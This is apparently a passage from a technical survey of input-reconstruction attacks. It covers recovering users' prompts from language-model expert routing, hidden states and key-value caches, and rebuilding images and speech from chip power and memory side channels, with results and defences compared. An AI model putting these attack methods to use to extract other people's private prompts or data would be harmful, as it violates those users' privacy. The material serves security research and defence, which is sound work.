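The count therefore only shows that recovery is possible in principle, and the evidence that it works is the 91.2%.

Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced a random fraction of the recorded experts with randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell as the fraction rose, but reconstruction was still possible. Each token has 96 selections, so if each selection has a 10% chance of being replaced, fewer than one token in 20,000 keeps an intact record. Looking up the exact record in a table would therefore almost always fail, but a trained decoder can still use the selections that are correct.

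The experiment has several limitations. The passages were short, so the accuracy on documents of hundreds or thousands of tokens is unknown. The decoders used selections from all 24 layers, while an attacker who hosts part of a model may see only a few. The training and test selections came from the same model, so it is unclear whether a decoder would work on a related model or after an operator renumbered the experts. The selections were also exact, apart from the random errors in the noise test.

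### What a side channel measures

A company that runs some of a model's layers for someone else can record the expert selections directly, but an attacker who only shares a machine with the victim has to measure them. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoEcho*, using a workstation with an AMD processor and an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. Their main victim was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which picks 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. The attacker's program ran on the same hardware as the victim and shared a software library with it. The program inferred the experts' activity from cache and memory timings on the processor, and from performance counters and memory timings on the graphics card.

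These measurements reveal less about prompts than about responses. The model processes a whole prompt at once and groups the tokens by expert, so the attacker learns only each expert's load (the number of tokens it received), not which tokens they were. But the model writes its response one token at a time, so the attacker can observe the set of experts used at each step.

Ding and colleagues used the loads to train classifiers that guess private details in synthetic health records, rather than to reconstruct the prompt's wording. With exact loads and a known template of about 50 tokens, a classifier named the right illness out of 116 in 99.9% of cases. With measured loads, the success rate on templated prompts was still 99.8%. On free-form descriptions of similar length, the classifier was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing, but this used exact loads. A language model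 wrote the descriptions, and real patients may express themselves less predictably. The number of experts also mattered. On TinyMixtral, which has only four per layer, accuracy on the same kind of description was 9.5%.

Loads can also reveal information about images. A classifier given the exact loads of a model that accepts images correctly identified the celebrity in a photograph, out of 300 possibilities, in 25.0% of cases.

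The responses leaked much more of their wording:

| Source of the selections | Active experts identified | Response tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record | 100% | 93.6% |
| Measured on the processor | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Measured on the graphics card | 94.3% | 82.5% |

The errors on the graphics card were partly systematic. Neighbouring experts share blocks of memory, so an idle expert between two active ones also looks active. The random corruption that Nuriyev and Kulp simulated does not reproduce this pattern.

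These results come from an otherwise idle machine. When three other users ran the same model at the same time, the share of experts identified fell to 81.4% on the processor and 68.3% on the graphics card. Ding and colleagues did not report how much text the attack could still recover under those conditions. Recovery also depended on the decoder's training text. A decoder trained on medical answers recovered only 67.8% of the tokens in general responses, even when given the exact expert selections. Training on medical, financial and general responses together raised this to 92.6%.

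The two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Ding and colleagues recovered over 90% of tokens with logistic regression, a simpler method than the single-token network that scored 63.1% on gpt-oss-20b. But DeepSeek's masks can carry up to 26 × log₂ C(64, 6), or about 680 bits per token, nearly twice as many as gpt-oss-20b's. The responses in each dataset also used at most about 40,000 different tokens.

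Nuriyev and Kulp's transformer might well recover more from measured responses than logistic regression does. It could not recover prompts from these measurements, because it needs a mask for every token and the measurements give only totals. Their 91.2% figure applies to prompts only if the attacker can see each token's routing, for example as a host in a distributed system.

### Why hidden states identify the prompt

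Hidden states contain the numbers from which the router computes its scores, so they reveal more than the expert selections do. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers at each layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

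A toy model with a single weight w illustrates the argument. Suppose the prompt "yes" produces the state w² and the prompt "no" produces 2w. The two states coincide only if w is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either. A real model's states are real-analytic functions, a type of smooth function, of billions of weights. Two such functions either agree everywhere or agree only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out agreement everywhere by constructing, for any two prompts, a choice of weights that gives them different states. They then proved that training by gradient descent from a random start does not move the weights into the zero-volume set where the states agree.

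The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have. At 16 bits each, the 4,096 numbers in a Llama state hold 65,536 bits. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 17 bits. For prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible final states, so some prompts must share the same final state.

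Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, and collisions seem to be extremely rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, making about five billion comparisons, and found no collisions. For two of the models, they also took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, the closest two states among the 100,000 prompts were 0.62 apart, while a collision was defined as a distance below one millionth.

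*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. But injectivity alone doesn't make an attack practical, because the theorem would still hold if two prompts' states differed only in the hundredth decimal place, and it gives no method for finding the prompt.

### Recovering one token at a time

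The search becomes manageable if the attacker has the hidden state at every position. In the models studied here, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, trying different tokens at each position until one reproduces the state there. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ to test every possible 20-token prompt.

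SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so success did not depend on the text being plausible. SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

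Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had described a similar search a few months earlier in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They used a language model to suggest likely next tokens, so they needed only about 100 trials per token. They also accepted approximate matches, because graphics processors can add numbers in different orders and give slightly different results for the same prompt. On 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, the search perfectly recovered every text from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7% of them from Llama-3.1-8B, at every layer tested. Most failures occurred because a likely but wrong token matched closely enough that the search accepted it before trying the right one.

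The attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) optimise all the tokens of a prompt together. The best attack at each depth exactly recovered 53% of prompts of up to 63 tokens from layer 2 of Llama-2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last of its 32 layers. Most of this decline probably comes from the optimisation getting stuck, as in the experiments on images, and not from a loss of information. The token-by-token search recovered 99.7% of texts from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, although the two experiments used different models and texts.

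Optimising all the tokens together also worked on much longer prompts. From the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, Dong and colleagues inverted a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. For an attacker without access to the weights, they trained an inverse network on examples, and it reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also considers an attacker with few queries and no auxiliary data.

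In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted a list of numbers freely until it reproduced the leaked state, then converted it to one of the nearest real tokens. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, this method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most errors were in common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can often tell whether a recovered prompt is right.

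When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through the model, correct prompts reproduced the leaked states almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumped and stayed high, ending about ten orders of magnitude above that of a correct prompt. An attacker can therefore find the first mistake without knowing the original prompt. SIPIT was 27 to 47 times faster on the same prompts and made no errors, so the slower method is useful mainly for showing how searches fail.

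### Shuffling, noise and quantization

Some systems for private inference shuffle the hidden states before another party sees them. If a scheme shuffles the N tokens and separately shuffles the d numbers within each token's state, there are N! × (d!)^N possible arrangements. The designers argued that nobody could try them all.

Thomas and colleagues handled shuffled numbers within a hidden state by sorting the numbers in both the leaked state and the candidate's state before comparing them. This works because (0.8, −1.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8, −1.2) give the same sorted list. To restore the token order, they looked for the state that a single token could produce by itself, then for one that depended on that token and one other, and so on. With both the numbers and the tokens shuffled, the search perfectly recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of texts. It remains open whether the search can be extended to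 a scheme that also moves numbers freely between tokens.

They then combined shuffling with other alterations of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives reconstruction quality as ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original text appears in the reconstruction in the same order. Each score comes from the layer that leaked most. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the random numbers added to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

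| Alteration | Unshuffled | Tokens and numbers shuffled | Model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, strength 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, strength 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

The scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Shuffling or weak noise alone gave little protection, but together they defeated this search without measurably lowering the benchmark score. Shuffling probably makes noise more effective against the attack because it gives the attacker many more chances to accept a false match, and one wrong token spoils the comparison for every later one. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still succeed. The conference version of the paper, *Hidden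 No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), proposes a defence called Cascade, which divides the tokens among several parties.

Noise becomes a problem for the attacker when it is large compared with the distance between candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still finds the right prompt if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. If those two are 0.6 apart, an error below 0.3 can't change the answer.

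Unlike adding noise to the states, quantizing a model's weights (rounding them) produces a slightly different model, and an attacker who runs the same quantized copy can still match its states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 50 of their ten-token prompts from models with 4-bit weights and found no collisions among the quantized models' states. Rounding the states instead would discard information that even an attacker with the right weights could not recompute.

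Dong and colleagues tested quantization, dropout (which randomly sets values to zero), noisy input embeddings and a differential-privacy method against their own attacks. Each defense either failed to stop the attack that works without the weights or seriously damaged the model's usefulness.

### Key-value caches

A language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every attention layer. It keeps them in a key-value cache while it writes a response, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Anyone who obtains the cache has another record of the prompt.

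*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes an attack that reverses the matrix multiplication that produces the cached keys and values. In the first layer, this directly gives the token's embedding, which the attacker can use to look up the token. The method works mostly in that layer and depends on an attention design that many newer models have replaced. A collision attack avoids these restrictions by trying candidate tokens and comparing the cache they produce with the leaked one, much like the search on hidden states. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the cache of a single layer is enough to recover a prompt.

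KV-Cloak, a defence from the same work as the collision attack, scrambles the cache with a reversible matrix operation. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports the KV-Cloak designers' finding that it reduced reconstructions to random noise with negligible loss of accuracy. Shuffling is also a reversible matrix operation, and it failed once somebody designed a search to undo it, so there is reason for caution about KV-Cloak.

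An attacker can sometimes learn about another user's prompt without seeing the cache's contents. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* summarises PromptPeek, an attack in which an ordinary user of a shared service submits guesses and watches the order in which the server answers them. The order shows whether a guess reused part of another user's cache, and therefore whether it began with the same text as that user's prompt.

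### Exact tokens and fluent mistakes

An attacker can recover the exact prompt from a slightly wrong hidden state. Tokens are discrete, so choosing the nearest one can remove a small error completely, while a larger error replaces the correct token with a different one. In images, a small error in the features usually leaves a small error in the pixels.

However, the replacement often makes sense. In the long prompts that Dong and colleagues recovered, most wrong tokens were near-synonyms. One reconstruction had "boyfriend" where the patient had written "friend", which changes a personal fact, whereas the function-word errors in Słowikowski and Majewski's work are usually harmless.

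*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) tries to recover only the meaning of the prompt. The attack predicts a hidden state of 2,048 numbers from physical measurements, and a trained decoder turns it into text. Injectivity helps little here because the attacker has an estimate of one state, not the exact state at every position. The decoder must fill in the wording from what it learned about typical prompts.

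*MoEcho* shows how convincing such mistakes can be. The model had written that Nvidia introduced its GeForce 256 graphics processor in 1999, but the reconstruction gave the year as 1989 and read equally well. An attacker with the model's weights could run both versions and compare their expert selections with the leaked ones. The decoder in *MoEcho* did not make this comparison, so a reader of the reconstruction could not tell from the leak that the year was wrong.

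## Hardware measurements: estimating an image directly from a trace

An attacker who measures a chip's power supply sees only a voltage that fluctuates as the chip works, not the network's activations. The simplest attacks convert this trace into an image using a fixed formula or a table of earlier measurements. A formula cannot fill gaps with plausible detail, as a generator trained on traces can, so any recognisable shapes in its output leaked from the chip. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, uses such a generator.

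### Matching the trace to the picture

These attacks target the first layer. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, give two reasons: the first layer works on the pixels themselves, and a convolution handles only a small patch of them at a time. The chip moves the convolution window across the picture in a fixed order, so an attacker who knows this order and the picture's width can match each part of the trace to its patch. For example, if the picture is 28 pixels wide and the chip processes one position per clock cycle, the 100th cycle corresponds to the 16th position in the fourth row.

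In VGG-16's second layer, by contrast, each output combines 576 activations, from nine positions in each of 64 feature maps. The attacker would still know the position, but would have to estimate the activations from one combined reading and then invert them to recover the pixels.

### A brain scan from an analog chip

Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, attacked an analog compute-in-memory chip, which multiplies and adds inside the memory that stores the weights. This chip computes with voltages on capacitors instead of digital arithmetic. It ran the first layer of VGG-16 on a greyscale brain scan.

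The hardware reads the pixels one bit at a time. For each position of the three-by-three window, it processes the lowest bit of all nine pixels, then the next bit, finishing with the highest after eight cycles. A 1 moves many of the capacitors away from their resting voltage, while a 0 leaves them there, so the current depends on how many of the nine bits are 1.

The researchers put a small resistor in each of the chip's two supply lines, at 0.45 and 0.9 volts, and amplified and recorded the voltage across it. They then computed a picture from each line separately:

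1. Cut the trace into segments, one for each bit at each position. A segment has about 125 samples.
2. Take the largest absolute value in each segment.
3. Rescale these peaks so that the smallest in the whole trace becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Each position now has eight scores, a₀ to a₇, which estimate the share of 1s among its nine bits.
4. Add up the scores, each multiplied by the value of its bit:

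brightness = 1 × a₀ + 2 × a₁ + 4 × a₂ + … + 128 × a₇

In a uniform grey area with brightness 200, or 11001000 in binary, the ideal scores are 1 for the bits worth 128, 64 and 8, which add up to 200, and 0 for the others. The formula uses neither the network's weights nor any training images.

Processing the bits separately also avoids the ambiguity of the Hamming weight. The brightness levels 15 and 240 both have four 1s in binary, but the 1s of 15 appear in the first four cycles and those of 240 in the last four.

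Even perfect scores give the wrong brightness at an edge. Suppose the left column of the window has brightness 10 and the other two columns have 200. Six of the nine pixels contain the bits worth 128 and 64, all nine contain the bit worth 8, and three contain the bit worth 2. The formula gives 137, the average of the nine pixels, although the middle pixel has brightness 200. The formula always returns this average when the scores are ideal, so a perfect measurement would produce the original picture blurred over three by three pixels.

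Measurement errors matter most in the highest bit. An error of 0.05 in a₇ shifts the brightness by 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 levels, while the same error in a₀ shifts it by only 0.05 levels. If all eight scores have independent errors of typical size 0.05, the brightness is off by about 7.4 levels, about one level more than from a₇ alone. If all eight are 0.05 too high, the errors add up to 12.75 levels.

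The rescaling step can cause such a shared error because it depends on the two most extreme peaks in the trace. One noise spike that widened the range of peaks by 20% would reduce all the other scores by a sixth, so an area with brightness 200 would come out at 167.

### Blur and measurement error

Wilhelmstätter and colleagues also computed a picture from the true share of 1s in each cycle, which shows how well the formula would do without measurement error. The table gives mean SSIM, which is SSIM averaged over small windows of the picture.

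| Source of the scores | Compared with the original scan | Compared with the picture from true shares |
|---|---|---|
| True shares of 1s | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.9-volt line | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.45-volt line | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Pooling nine pixels lowers SSIM by 0.08. Measurement lowers it by another 0.21 on the 0.9-volt line and 0.24 on the 0.45-volt line. SSIM losses are not strictly additive, but measurement causes similar losses (0.21 and 0.26) in the last column, where there is no blur. Most of the loss therefore comes from the measurement, and a better measurement could improve the image considerably.

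An attacker who knew the weights might be able to correct part of this damage. The 0.9-volt line powers only results of +1, so a pixel that the chip multiplies mostly by positive weights probably draws more current from it than one multiplied mostly by negative weights. The formula treats all nine pixels alike, but the attacker could allow for this difference. A reconstruction could also score above 0.92. Neighbouring windows share six of their nine pixels, so exact counts from overlapping windows would reveal more than the averages do. However, working out individual pixels from these counts involves subtracting similar numbers, which would magnify the noise in real measurements.

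All these scores come from a single displayed scan, which the researchers took from a 2024 announcement about the world's most powerful MRI machine. They note that the scores are well above zero, but random masks also scored above zero, and the paper gives no random-mask baseline for this scan. The reconstructions show the scan's main structures, but one sharp scan isn't enough to tell whether a small lesion would be visible in a reconstruction of an ordinary one.

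A commercial chip might also power other circuits from the same supply lines, which would add their current to every reading.

### How the measurement distorts a trace

Wei and colleagues describe the measurement errors in their attack on a network running on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. They measured the voltage across a resistor in the chip's supply line. The signal was only a few millivolts, about as large as the noise, so they needed an amplifier. The amplifier passed on changes in the voltage but not its steady level, which made the trace sag below zero towards the end. The chip's wiring also stored charge, so each cycle's current ran over into the following cycles.

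The researchers filtered out the highest-frequency noise and restored the steady level using a simulation of the amplifier circuit. They then aligned the trace with the clock by searching for the shape of a typical one-cycle pulse. Finally, they fitted a charging and discharging curve to each cycle and subtracted the curve's tail from the cycles that followed.

Alignment is especially important on a chip that processes bits one at a time. If an attacker cuts the analog chip's trace one cycle too late, each score counts for half of what it should, and the next position's lowest bit replaces the current position's highest bit. An area with brightness 200 comes out at 100, while one with brightness 201, which looks the same to a person, comes out at 228.

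Each reading also combines the effects of several pixels. On Wei and colleagues' FPGA, the power in a cycle depended on the change from one window to the next, which involves 12 pixels for a three-by-three kernel and 30 for a five-by-five one. Twelve pixels have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations of values, too many to try one by one.

### Digits from a threshold or a table

Wei and colleagues' simpler attack recovers only a silhouette, not the brightness of individual pixels. When all the pixels in the convolution circuit are the same, little changes from one cycle to the next and the power stays low. The attacker picks a power threshold and marks every position below it as background. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights or practice on the chip beforehand.

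The attack was tested on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, each 28 by 28 pixels. A classifier recognized 81.6% of the recovered silhouettes when the network used three-by-three kernels and 64.6% when it used five-by-five kernels. The larger kernel does worse because one bright pixel anywhere in its window makes the position look like foreground, which thickens the strokes until a 1 can resemble an 8.

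The second attack recovers brightness, but the attacker first has to run known pictures through the chip. A convolutional layer applies its kernels to the same picture one after another, so each patch produces a series of readings. The attacker stores known patches with their readings from nine kernels, then looks up the stored patches whose readings are similar to those of the private picture. On average, this left about 1,600 candidates per cycle. Since neighbouring patches overlap, the attacker chooses candidates that agree on the pixels they share. With a table built from 300 digits, the classifier recognized 89.8% of the reconstructions of 200 others.

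The researchers also tried one mammogram of 168 by 84 pixels, using the table built from digits. The reconstruction showed the outline of the breast and its gradual lightening towards the centre, but not every detail. Both attacks rely on a line buffer, a small memory that feeds the picture to the convolution circuit one pixel per cycle. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) points out that using a line buffer is a specific design choice, and Wei and colleagues say that their method does not carry over directly to graphics processors.

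Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, replaced the oscilloscope with a sensor on the victim's chip. In each cycle, the sensor sends a signal down a chain of 256 delay elements and records how far it travels, a distance that shrinks when the supply voltage drops. The researchers averaged measurements from thousands of runs on the same picture, then applied a threshold and a smoothing filter. For one test digit, the resulting image had a correlation with the original of 0.79 on their best laboratory board and 0.72 on a chip rented from Amazon, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.55 when the sensor and the network were in different regions of the Amazon chip. Amazon gave each customer a whole chip, so the researchers had to act as both attacker and victim.

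The digit became recognisable after about 200 runs. With a camera that takes 30 pictures per second, the scene would have to stay still for about seven seconds for 200 runs, and for more than three minutes for the 6,000 runs used on Amazon's chip. The pictures do not have to be identical. Moini and colleagues imitated camera noise by flipping the lowest bit of 20% to 80% of the pixels, chosen at random, in each of 6,000 copies. This lowered the correlation from 0.83 to between 0.75 and 0.80. They did not test a scene with movement.

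### What black backgrounds hide

In Moini and colleagues' test digit, only 125 of the 784 pixels belong to the foreground, so an all-black picture would classify 84% of the pixels correctly as foreground or background. Wei and colleagues' silhouettes averaged 86.2% with the smaller kernel and 74.6% with the larger one. Although 74.6% is lower than an all-black picture would score on that digit, the classifier recognized nearly two thirds of the larger kernel's silhouettes.

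Brightness errors can be just as misleading. When Wei and colleagues averaged all the candidates for each pixel instead of choosing ones that agreed, the average error rose from 1.65 to 2.98 levels out of 255, while the share of recognized digits fell from 89.8% to 15%. Both errors look small because the black background dominates the average.

Black is also the easiest background to detect. When the window contains zeros, the circuit's adders do almost no work, so the digit stands out. Moini and colleagues changed the background imperceptibly, from 0 to 1, and the correlation on one board fell from 0.82 to 0.62. In the noise test, flipping the lowest bit of every pixel had almost the same effect because it also changed the background from 0 to 1. The digits remained recognisable after smoothing. Reconstructed pictures of clothing had recognisable outlines but lacked the texture of the fabric.

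Recognition rates for digits are also a weak test of reconstruction, because an outline is usually enough to tell ten digits apart but the outline of a head does not show whose face it is. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold can fail when the background is cluttered. Etim and colleagues used colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but trained models supplied part of the result. The attack in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) uses a trained model to predict private attributes of the input directly from electromagnetic traces, without reconstructing an image.

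### Exact values from one operation at a time

Small microcontrollers perform multiplications one at a time, so an attacker can examine each one separately. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used this in *CSI Neural Network* to estimate an input from a single recording of a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions. The attacker must know the network's weights. In a fully connected first layer, the chip multiplies each input number by one weight per neuron, so a single run contains many products of the same unknown number. For each possible value of that number, the attacker calculates the Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits) of each product and checks how well the results match the recording.

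The repeated products reduce the ambiguity of a single Hamming weight. The numbers 3 and 5 both contain two 1s in binary, but multiplying them by 3 gives 9, which has two 1s, and 15, which has four. Some pairs, such as 3 and 6, remain indistinguishable because doubling a whole number only shifts its bits, so both give the same Hamming weight with every multiplier. Batina and colleagues' microcontroller used floating-point numbers, which store a number's scale in separate bits, so the attack could recover the scale separately.

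The attack needed at least 20 multiplications per input. The 2018 paper demonstrated it on the bytes of one input value, not on a complete image. In *Poster*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) presented the single-measurement attack on its own. Horváth and colleagues warn that if an attacker has also extracted the weights from traces, any errors in those weights will carry over to the reconstructed input.

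The timing attack on zero-skipping in *Leaky Nets* recovered digit outlines but not general images, probably because most photographs have few pixels that are exactly zero. Two other leaks in the same study revealed far more.

One leak came from floating-point arithmetic on a simple 8-bit microcontroller. To convert a pixel to a floating-point number, the processor doubles it until it reaches at least 128. A pixel with brightness 10 takes four doublings, so the conversion time shows that it lies between 8 and 15. The timing of later multiplications then reveals that the pixel is 1.25 times 8, or 10. The other leak came from dividing each pixel by 255 before the first layer, as some networks do. Each 1 in the binary result required an extra subtraction, which appeared as a double peak in the power trace.

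Both methods recovered every sample picture exactly, including colour photographs of a car and a dog from ImageNet. A formula can therefore recover complex pictures if the processor leaks enough about each operation. But the floating-point attack was difficult on the two 32-bit processors in the study, where the conversion took nearly constant time. The division still leaked on one of them, while the other had a hardware divider that always took 32 cycles. FPGAs and dedicated accelerators perform many operations at once, which makes it very difficult to time any single one.

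## Hardware measurements: generative models trained on traces

An attacker who has no formula for a chip's leakage can learn the relation between traces and pictures from examples. Security researchers call this profiling. It resembles training an inverse network, with traces in place of features:

1. The attacker obtains a device like the victim's and runs the same or a similar network on it.
2. The attacker feeds in thousands of known pictures and records a trace for each one.
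3. A generator learns to turn these traces back into their pictures.
4. The attacker records a trace while the victim's device processes a private picture, and the generator turns it into an estimate.

During training, the generator learns which readings in a trace matter and how to combine them, so the attacker does not have to know this in advance. Suppose 100 readings depend on the same pixel, and the noise in each is five times as large as the pixel's effect. A single reading is nearly useless, but averaging all 100 reduces independent noise to half the pixel's effect, which is enough for a rough estimate.

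Yuan, Wang and Zhang introduced this method in *Private Image Reconstruction from System Side Channels Using Generative Models* (ICLR 2021). They attacked libjpeg and uPNG, libraries that decompress JPEG and PNG files, rather than a neural network. Decompression often comes just before a network analyses the picture. They point out that typical network operations, such as matrix multiplication, access memory in the same way whatever the input, so this leak generally reveals nothing about a network's input. Software that skips inactive neurons, such as the language model software that Jo and colleagues attacked, is an exception.

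### The parts of the generator

The first part is a trace encoder, which condenses a long trace into 128 numbers. When libjpeg decompresses a picture, it accesses memory about 740,000 times, and only a small portion of these accesses depend on the picture. Yuan and colleagues fold the record of accesses into a grid, so that accesses close together in time mostly stay close together, and a convolutional network then condenses the grid. With so few numbers, the encoder has little room for noise and has to keep what best predicts the picture.

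An image decoder then expands the 128 numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 values. Most of the detail has to come from what the decoder learned about faces or bedrooms in training. Yuan and colleagues also train a second encoder that condenses the original picture into 128 numbers. They train the decoder on both lists, so it can learn what pictures look like even from examples whose traces contain little information. A penalty pulls the list from the trace towards the one from the picture.

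The reconstruction loss compares the output with the true picture. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, describes Power2Picture, a 2023 attack on a network running on an FPGA. Its loss has three terms:

loss = pixel error + error in horizontal changes + error in vertical changes

Each term is a mean squared error, and a change is the difference between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the true brightnesses in a row are 100, 100, 220 and 220. A blurred guess of 100, 140, 180 and 220 has a pixel error of 800. A guess that keeps the sharp edge but is about 28 levels too bright everywhere has the same pixel error. The error in horizontal changes is 3,200 for the blurred guess and zero for the sharp one, so the added terms favour the sharp edge. Adding these terms significantly improved the reconstructions.

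An adversarial loss also discourages blur, by penalizing pictures that a second network can tell from real ones. In Yuan and colleagues' framework, the network trained with this loss receives only the decoder's picture, not the trace, so it can make a faint shape clearer but can't recover anything the decoder missed. *PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the second network the power data along with the picture, so it can also reject a realistic brain scan that doesn't match that data. This network evaluates overlapping patches instead of the whole scan, which encourages fine local detail. Power2Picture uses no adversarial loss.

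### One bit per memory access

Yuan and colleagues compared three views of the same memory accesses. An attacker who watches the processor's cache learns all but the last six bits of each address, and one who watches memory pages learns all but the last twelve. The third view gives a single bit per access, showing whether the program read or wrote data.

For each reconstruction, the researchers used SSIM to find the most similar picture among 100 candidates that included the original. The table shows how often that picture was the original in attacks on libjpeg.

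| View of the memory accesses | Faces | People in motion | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache lines | 47.3% | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| Memory pages | 16.2% | 35.9% | 2.3% |
| Read or write only | 19.6% | 33.4% | 2.2% |
| Guessing | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The read/write bits revealed about as much as the memory pages, which is less surprising given the length of the trace. At one bit per access, 740,000 accesses can carry up to 740,000 bits, nearly twice as many as the uncompressed picture. The useful amount is much smaller, since most accesses do not depend on the picture.

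These rates do not measure how well the attack identifies people. Unlike in Hoefler and colleagues' face test, the original picture was always among the candidates, so a matching background or skin tone could help find it.

The adversarial stage raised the match rate for people in motion from 24.5% to 33.4% with read/write bits, but lowered the rate for faces from 50.0% to 47.3% with cache lines.

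The traces were also cleaner than a real attacker's would be. Yuan and colleagues logged every memory access with a monitoring tool and calculated what each kind of attacker would see, so no record was missing or wrong. They knew of no real attack that used read/write patterns. Their result shows that these patterns contain enough information to match some pictures, but not that anyone can collect them well enough in practice.

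### How much noise a generator tolerates

Wang and colleagues tested noise in a simulation of a chip that computes inside resistive memory. The chip runs a network that outlines tumours in brain scans of 256 by 256 pixels. For each position of the first layer's window, they combined the power used for the eight input bits, using the same weighting that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues later applied to measured traces. They calculated one map from the power of the memory array and another from the power of the circuits that convert its results to digital form. The generator translates the two maps into a scan, so its input already resembles a picture.

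They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the largest value in each map. At 20%, or about 51 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the brain tissue disappeared from the maps and only the outline of the skull stood out. The generator still restored the tumour and the main structures in the four example scans, although it left out some folds of the brain's surface and added others.

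Averaging explains part of this result. Independent noise of 51 levels shrinks to about 10 when averaged over a patch of five by five positions, so a large tumour can remain detectable. A fold only a pixel or two wide has too few positions to average, so the generator relies more on what folds usually look like, and it may miss or invent details that could matter to a doctor.

The evidence for PowerGAN is limited in other ways. Wang and colleagues show pictures but give no similarity scores. They split 3,143 scans at random into training, validation and test sets, so neighbouring sections of the same brain may be in both the training and test sets. They also simulated only random noise, not the repeating errors of real measurements.

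Talking Traces, a 2026 attack that Meyers also describes, reconstructed one-second recordings of 35 spoken words from measured traces of an FPGA's voltage. The victim network received each recording as a spectrogram, an 80-by-81 grid of values showing how strong each frequency is over time. A classifier recognised the word in 92.2% of the original spectrograms. The table gives its accuracy on spectrograms reconstructed from a single trace of each recording and from an average of ten traces.

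| Board and generator | Single trace | Average of ten traces |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller FPGA, encoder and decoder | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Smaller FPGA, with diffusion model | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Larger FPGA, encoder and decoder | 55.9% | 68.9% |
| Larger FPGA, with diffusion model | 62.7% | 73.8% |

On the smaller FPGA, the generator handled the noise in a single trace almost as well as averaging multiple traces did. On the larger one, averaging still helped a lot, but an attacker normally has only one trace of a private recording. The diffusion model refines the decoder's rough spectrogram without taking the trace as input.

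The researchers also measured how much accuracy the decoder alone loses. They paired it with an encoder that took the original spectrogram as input instead of a trace, and the classifier recognised 90.1% of the decoder's outputs. On the smaller FPGA, the decoder therefore accounts for about two percentage points of the loss, and the remaining nine come from the trace and the difficulty of interpreting it.

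The attack did much worse when the victim network received the raw sound wave. At best, a classifier recognised 35.8% of the reconstructions, compared with 86.1% of the originals. The generator recovered when a sound occurred and how loud it was, but not its individual frequencies.

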